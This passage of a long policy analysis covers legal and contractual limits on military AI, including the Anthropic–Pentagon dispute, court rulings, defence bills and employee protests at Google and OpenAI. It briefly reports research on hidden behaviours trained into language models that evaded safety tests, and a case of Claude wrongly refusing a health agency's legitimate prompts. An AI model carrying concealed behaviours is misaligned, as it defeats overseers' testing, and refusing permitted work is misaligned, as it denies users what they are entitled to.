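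Liability could even discourage oversight. If knowing about a misuse makes a supplier easier to sue, its lawyers may advise it not to look. Turner counters that a record of careful reviews would help the company defend itself against a negligence claim. That may be true if leaders followed the reviewers' advice. If they overrode a warning and a strike then killed a family, the same record would be strong evidence for lawyers representing the family, unless the company managed to keep it privileged.

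Compensation also comes late. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs waited about 18 years to win on appeal. In the meantime, Congress can change the rules, as it did in 2008 when it gave retroactive immunity to telephone companies that had helped the government with warrantless surveillance.

### Licences that bar military use

A developer that publishes its model has little except the licence to limit how others use it. Meta, for example, banned military use of its Llama models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama for military intelligence. Meta said this broke its terms, but it had no practical way to take the model back. That same month, Meta exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from the ban.

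A licence that bans military use also conflicts with the rules of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, requires licences to allow use in every field. Its definition of open-source AI likewise requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose. In 2019 the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights, and the initiative said the licence was not open source.

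Supporters of the rule defend it on practical grounds. If one author banned armies and another banned oil companies, their code would be very difficult to combine in a product that anyone could use. The GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, goes further and forbids people who pass on the code from adding restrictions. An engineer who builds on such code and distributes the result can't lawfully add a ban on military use, even if they don't care about the "open source" label.

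If a ban is valid, the copyright owner can ask a court to order a private company to stop violating it. But when the US government, or a contractor acting with its authorisation, infringes a copyright, a federal statute allows the owner to claim only money. Copyright also may not cover model weights at all, since they are produced by a training process rather than a human author.

A licence's ban on military use can be unusually durable if hundreds of volunteers each own the copyright in their part of a project. Nobody, including a new chief executive, could relax the ban for the whole project without the agreement of all of them. But enforcement would depend on a volunteer with the money to sue.

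### American law

A statute binds the military regardless of what its suppliers have agreed to. By June 2026, five senators had introduced bills on military AI. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that most of the bills rely on human judgement as the main safeguard, although none fully defines it.

The bills differ in how much they would regulate. Slotkin's consists almost entirely of three bans, on using AI in nuclear launch decisions, to monitor people in the United States, and to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and Gillibrand's would send uncertain results to a person for further review. The sponsors do not oppose military AI. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Slotkin's office, begins by urging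 the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale".

These proposals are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Section 1647 of the Senate's version for fiscal year 2027 would cover both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, ensure that it follows the law, and understand the situation in which it operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk levels, each with a required level of human judgement, and train staff to question the AI's outputs. The bill also contains Slotkin's three bans, but omits the waiver that her own bill would allow for autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances.

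Section 1647 would remove one doubt about Directive 3000.09 by making clear that the rules cover software that only proposes targets. The army with ten officers would have to comply but might still be able to approve 6,000 targets a day. Just Security points out that none of the proposals deals with the pace of AI-assisted warfare. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an average of 425 a day.

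Liang notes other gaps in the Senate committee's text. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, and it would not stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that recommends or influences the use of force. The updated directive would have to address human responsibility, testing and intervention, but the Pentagon would write the requirements. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen the rules on human control.

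Neither version had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. As of 15 October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill, without additions that might harm the AI chip industry. Negotiators from both chambers have to agree on a single text, and they could drop any of the AI provisions. The president then has to sign it. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

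Even if the Senate's text became law, the Pentagon would do most of the enforcement. Its officials would carry out the reviews, and its testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could hold hearings or withhold money. None of the provisions that Liang or Just Security describes would let an injured person sue. Courts often won't hear cases from people who only suspect surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to do so.

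The bills also mostly ignore engineers' other demand, a limit on sales. Just Security notes that they don't cover transfers of military AI, and that existing export rules for it are unclear. The government can use those rules quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. But no AI-specific rule seems to require officials to consider how a foreign buyer might treat civilians, as American policy on conventional arms does.

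### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind several armies at once. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block them.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with countries agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

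*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the draft text was weakened. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. By about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but now left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold holds the United States partly responsible for the weaker text.

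The result keeps the talks going, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement". But Russia or the United States can block binding rules in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Members can also leave, and in 2025 five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty because they feared an attack. Countries might likewise withdraw from a ban on autonomous weapons just when their armies most wanted to use them. Such a ban might also leave out software that proposes targets for people to approve, and it would not cover domestic surveillance.

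### Should private limits wait for public law?

Tillipman thinks that Congress and the courts should decide how the military may use AI, because purchasing rules were never well suited to the job. Gantt goes further and argues that private limits do harm, because people who believe a contract protects them have less reason to demand a law. Gantt therefore considers an illusion of protection worse than an obvious lack of it. Gantt's example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate investigation exposed spying on Americans and the public reacted.

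The events of 2026 don't fit this argument well. Anthropic's private limits led to a public fight with the Pentagon, and several senators introduced bills within months. Gantt accepts that the fight drew attention but replies that the limits would have taken effect quietly if the Pentagon had agreed to them. This is a good objection to secret limits, but engineers who insist on published ones give legislators a text to criticise or copy. Turner has invited suggestions on how the framework should inform a law.

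Some of Gantt's other objections also apply to public law. Gantt expects judges to be very reluctant to stop a president's military use of AI because of a contract, but they might be almost as reluctant under a statute. A statute makes activity on a classified network visible only if it gives someone the power to inspect it. Legislatures also loosen laws. Gantt presents the 2008 amendments to the surveillance act as part of the same history of reform, but they authorised broad surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also collects Americans' messages.

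The best argument for private limits is speed. OpenAI amended its contract within days of a public backlash, while Congress had not passed the defence bill five months after the Senate committee approved its text. The military was using AI throughout that time. A private limit would have been useful then, even if a later chief executive could have dropped it, as long as the supplier could see what the military was doing and suspend the service.

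Public law is still necessary, because no private arrangement stops both the company and the government from dropping a limit when it becomes inconvenient. It would work best alongside technical controls. Congress could set the limit, require the military to use models that someone can monitor, and give an independent body with security clearance the power to order a suspension. Then the supplier would not have to choose between its largest customer and its own rules.

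Under Turner's framework, the company could retire its own standard if Congress passed matching, binding standards with "independent enforcement authority", as long as the chief scientist and five of the seven reviewers agreed that the law was at least as strict. The Senate's defence bill would probably not qualify, because it leaves most of the enforcement to the Pentagon.

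## What happened when Anthropic held to its limits?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a supplier can hold a government to limits in a contract. The company kept its two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The government also tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the government's reasons.

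### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always contained both limits, and for a long time nobody at the Pentagon seems to have treated them as a danger. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin writes that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. It then awarded the company the $200 million agreement of July 2025.

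Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. The version of Claude it built for national security users scored each prompt for risk, but the company could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. If an office had used Claude to track Americans, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from someone else.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every use restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

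On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued his "any lawful use" memo, which made this demand a policy for every supplier. In it he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The memo made a compromise harder, because exempting Anthropic would now break a rule that its rivals had to follow.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, still exchanged draft contract language for weeks with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

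Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that can exclude a company from defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was a danger to the military and that the military could not do without it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

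### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth objected mainly to a private company setting the limits. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". This objection applies even though Anthropic had only two restrictions, because a private company would still be overruling elected officials on something the law allows.

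The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might interfere in a war. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company believed the military had crossed a red line. He described the model as a black box under the control of a hostile party.

This fear came from two incidents. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive later questioned a military software contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Nobody has said publicly whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

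The telephone call is the Pentagon's best example, because an officer facing a missile attack can't wait for someone in San Francisco to answer the phone. But the two sides could have solved that problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance, starting with automatic missile defences, which Anthropic's public statement did not mention.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it, because commanders then can't be certain what they will be able to do.

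### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. In his public refusal, he accepted that the military makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

This is a good defence of the limit on autonomous weapons. A manufacturer can refuse to certify an aircraft for a flight it hasn't tested, and nobody would call that a veto over the air force. The defence works less well for the limit on surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The second argument is about what the law should be, which is normally a question for Congress. But the Pentagon gives up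 less by accepting a limit on watching Americans at home than by accepting one on how it fights.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic apparently cannot interfere with a model after delivering it. It told Lin's court that it could not then see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

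The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future version. This worry is more serious, because researchers have trained hidden behaviours into language models that ordinary safety tests did not reveal, so the Pentagon's testing might miss a deliberate change. But any supplier could make such a change. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

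The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI makes the technical argument look even weaker. If OpenAI's cloud deployment works as the company describes, it gives OpenAI more power to interrupt the military than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement from OpenAI, which had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon seems to have worried less about a supplier having technical control than about what the supplier might use it for.

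### The designation

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose this ban.

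The formal determination followed on 3 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if all of them took effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract it had been negotiating.

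### The rivals' agreements

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a message to staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

By May, Google and several other companies had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. These agreements weakened Anthropic's position more than any court ruling could, because Anthropic's limits caused problems for the Pentagon only while it had no good substitute for Claude.

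Moving to other models still took months. In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Other parts of the government continued to turn to Anthropic. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

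### Why there are two court cases

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems. The other is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

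| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
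| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Anthropic's victory in California did not cancel the designation under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling protects the company from Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors and from most of the agencies' orders to stop using Claude. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do on them.

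### Lin's ruling

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for about two years, and she found that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

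Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well. Hegseth was required to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he discussed none in his letters to the committees. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic had no chance to correct the mistake about switching Claude off, because it saw the government's reasoning only after it sued.

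Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been more cautious from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk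 Label*.

In September, Judge Gregory Katsas held, in an opinion Rao joined, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a national security risk that the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under their reading, the government does not have to show that the supplier intends harm.

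Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but he disagreed that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument, which relies on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" because the same post complained at length about that refusal.

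### Why the courts disagreed

The disagreement comes partly from the different wording of the two laws. One covers threats from an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a Top Secret clearance. The 2018 law covers threats from a "person", which certainly includes such a company. Its list of threats ends with "otherwise manipulate". A judge could read that phrase to cover a supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks, or could limit it to secret tampering like the other items on the list.

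The two courts also judged different actions. Lin reviewed the designation, Trump's order to every agency, and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. A dispute over one contract term doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain, and Anthropic's refusal explains that decision much better.

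Katsas has the better argument about what caused the designation. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he would designate it if it did not sign, which strongly suggests that signing would have prevented the designation. Lin relied on a later statement by government lawyers that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. That statement may reflect the lawyers' difficulties in court more than Hegseth's thinking in February.

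But an accurate account of why the Pentagon acted does not show that Claude was a supply chain risk. If being unpredictable is enough to make a model a supply chain risk, every language model is one. If the Pentagon also needs a reason to distrust the supplier, and refusing a contract term counts as one, the government can turn any failed negotiation over limits into a security finding. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that this creates uncertainty for other contractors.

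### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion. Constantin reports that she read the law as covering suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. In her view, Congress was concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She therefore did not need to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In a related criticism, Frazier says the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

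On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objects that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

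The complaint about notice may be the easier one to win. In August the same appeals court ruled in favour of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The government has to warn a company and let it respond before applying such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. The Pentagon says Anthropic's case was urgent, yet it gave itself six months to stop using Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime.

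The D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, have urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

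### Similar terms for civilian agencies

Hegseth's memo applies only to the Pentagon, but the General Services Administration (GSA) has tried to put similar terms into civilian contracts. In March 2026, it proposed a clause that would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and would bar refusals based on a supplier's policies. GSA revised the draft in June.

The government has a practical reason to want such a clause. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody there seems to have suspected bad faith. Still, a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and it should not have to negotiate with a software company each time a filter wrongly blocks a question.

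A clause broad enough to prevent every such refusal would also affect the limits engineers care about most. GSA's customers include agencies that can investigate and detain people. If GSA's terms matched the Pentagon's, a supplier that insisted on a surveillance limit could lose nearly the whole federal government as a customer, without any designation or court case.

A licence for any lawful purpose would remove the supplier's contractual right to object. A ban on refusals would go further, because it could force the supplier to change the model or its safety systems. GSA could meet the health agency's need with a narrower requirement, such as a duty to correct mistaken refusals within a day, without changing published limits on surveillance.

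### Limits that lasted as long as the sale

Anthropic never had to give up its limits. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether that law lets the government take a model and ignore the supplier's restrictions. The Pentagon found other suppliers, which it could have done lawfully without calling Anthropic a security risk. Even if Anthropic won completely in the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again or accept the same limits from another supplier.

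The case also exposes a problem for suppliers who want to enforce their limits technically. Anthropic did well in California partly because it could not interfere with Claude once the military had it. A supplier that followed the Turner framework would keep the ability to suspend a military customer, which is very close to what Michael said he feared. According to Constantin, a presidential memo has also required suppliers since June to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. A supplier therefore needs the Pentagon's consent to the controls it would use to enforce its limits against the Pentagon.

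Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would also have to rely on its contract.

For engineers who want published limits, the most important open question is whether publicity protects a supplier or endangers it. If Lin is right, Anthropic suffered because it argued in public, but doing so also gave it a constitutional defence that a company negotiating in secret might not have. If Katsas is right, the government may exclude a supplier for refusing its terms, and explaining the refusal publicly does not protect the supplier.

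## What have workers gained by refusing?

Anthropic's managers chose to keep their limits, but managers at the other large suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms, so employees there who wanted limits had to press management for them. Google's staff have been trying the longest. In 2018 they got the company out of a Pentagon programme and won a ban on weapons work, which lasted more than six years. In 2026 they won no known changes to a much broader contract.

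In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. By the next spring about 6,500 academics had signed, including more than half the professors in the top 20 American physics departments. The pledge gave the programme's opponents in Congress a useful argument. But most of the money went to weapons laboratories and companies, and some university researchers still wanted funding. The government closed the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and continued missile defence under another name.

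### Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in 2017, but most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. An employee letter asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, which it did not do, but it left the project and never rejoined.

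The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Computer Weekly notes that Maven has reportedly been used for targeting in the Iran war. The staff had ended their company's part in the project but not the project itself. That is enough for an engineer who wants to avoid taking part, but not for one who wants fewer AI-assisted strikes.

In March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after the protest.

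### The weapons ban and its removal

A week after announcing that it would leave Maven, Google published its AI principles, which banned weapons and some surveillance. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google's AI principles affected its business at first. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. In 2022 it accepted a share of the replacement contract.

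By 2024 some employees thought Google was breaking its own rules. That May, nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter that, according to TIME, asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military users from DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to keep them out in future. At a staff meeting in June, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its requests.

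In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement and has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that nothing about the principles had changed. On his last day at the company, Turner pointed out in a staff discussion channel that the old and new versions contradicted each other, and many colleagues there said they were disappointed.

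Google's ban is still the largest concession technology workers have won on military AI. It lasted six years and eight months, and for part of that time it probably kept the company from taking work that its rivals accepted.

### Pledges never to build autonomous weapons

In 2018, more than a hundred students, many of them at Stanford, promised to refuse job interviews with Google unless it committed to staying out of military technology. Google never made that commitment, and nobody seems to have tracked how many of the students kept their word.

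In July of that year, more than 2,400 researchers and 160 organisations signed the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. They promised not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg signed individually, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

The signatories made demands only of themselves, so the pledge won no concessions. Its success depends on whether they kept it. That was easy while Google, their employer, banned weapons work, but became much harder in April 2026, when the company gave the Pentagon access to Gemini without a binding limit on autonomous weapons. Turner argued that signatories who stayed should explain how this fitted the pledge, say they no longer held to it, or leave. Dean left Google in August, but has not publicly linked his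 departure to the Pentagon deal.

A signatory who stayed could answer that Google supplies a general-purpose model, not a weapon. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind researcher who opposes the deal but says models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone. This defence is fair for now, but it depends on the state of the technology, and the pledge contained no such condition. The word "support" left unclear what signatories should do about a model that could help with many military tasks, perhaps including this one.

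Surveys suggest that many AI researchers object to autonomous weapons but that relatively few object to all military work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. At about the same time, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals in the United States about projects funded by the Pentagon. Roughly a quarter felt negative about working on them, and the rest were positive or neutral.

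These results are consistent if most people in the field care more about how the technology is used than about who buys it. They would then be open to military work under some conditions, though neither survey tested which ones would persuade them. Both surveys predate the full-scale war in Ukraine, which made many engineers more sympathetic to defence work, and the arrival of language models on classified networks. There seems to be no comparable survey from 2025 or 2026. Petitions from those years are a poor substitute because they count only people who objected strongly enough to sign.

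### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February 2026, while Anthropic faced the Pentagon's ultimatum, employees of Google and OpenAI published the open letter mentioned earlier. It asked both companies to "continue to refuse the Department of War's current demands" on domestic mass surveillance and on killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organisers believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as Axios reported.

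The letter had just over 200 signatures on the evening of 26 February, more than 450 when Engadget counted, and nearly 900 by the time Fortune (2026) covered it on 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand.

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement the day after that first count. The following week it added the two clauses on surveillance of Americans. Staff can take some credit, since the deal had caused dissent inside OpenAI. But customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and lawyers were publicly criticizing the published wording in detail. It is impossible to say how much each of these mattered. The new clauses did not address autonomous weapons, the letter's other subject.

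At Google, more than 100 AI staff also wrote to Dean asking for the same two limits on Gemini, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. Turner, who organised the petition, puts the final number at about 250. He later regretted that it asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans. The organisers had copied Anthropic's limits, so they gave up protection for everyone else before Google replied.

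Dean then joined employees of Google and OpenAI in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity, but the New York Times reported that the Google employees' signatures added to officials' doubts about Google. Some officials feared that Google would agree to wide military use and then back out again. The brief may therefore have slowed the negotiations, but it did not stop them.

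### Google signs anyway

Turner spent these weeks trying to give Google something specific to offer the Pentagon. He took holiday to write the framework and had experts in military and surveillance law comment on it. He planned for Dean to take it to Pichai. At a lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the proposed review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

On 1 April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They did not reply. When he reminded them, one sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline for new contract terms was 8 July and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. He again got no reply. Meanwhile, managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign an any-lawful-use deal.

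The people asked to evaluate the framework never gave a view, so Google never rejected it on its merits. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the framework would work, but it shows how easily a company can ignore a detailed proposal when nobody has a duty to answer it. Turner had sent his through the chief executive of his own division and still could not get a yes or no.

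Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that employees had asked Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified defence work. According to IBTimes UK, more than 600 employees signed the request, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. News that Google had signed the deal broke within a day. Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 p.m. and says that Google never announced the deal to its staff.

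Nolan reports that signatures kept arriving afterwards and reached about a thousand. That is around 0.5% of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, compared with almost 5% for the Maven letter. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The memo did not explicitly mention the agreement.

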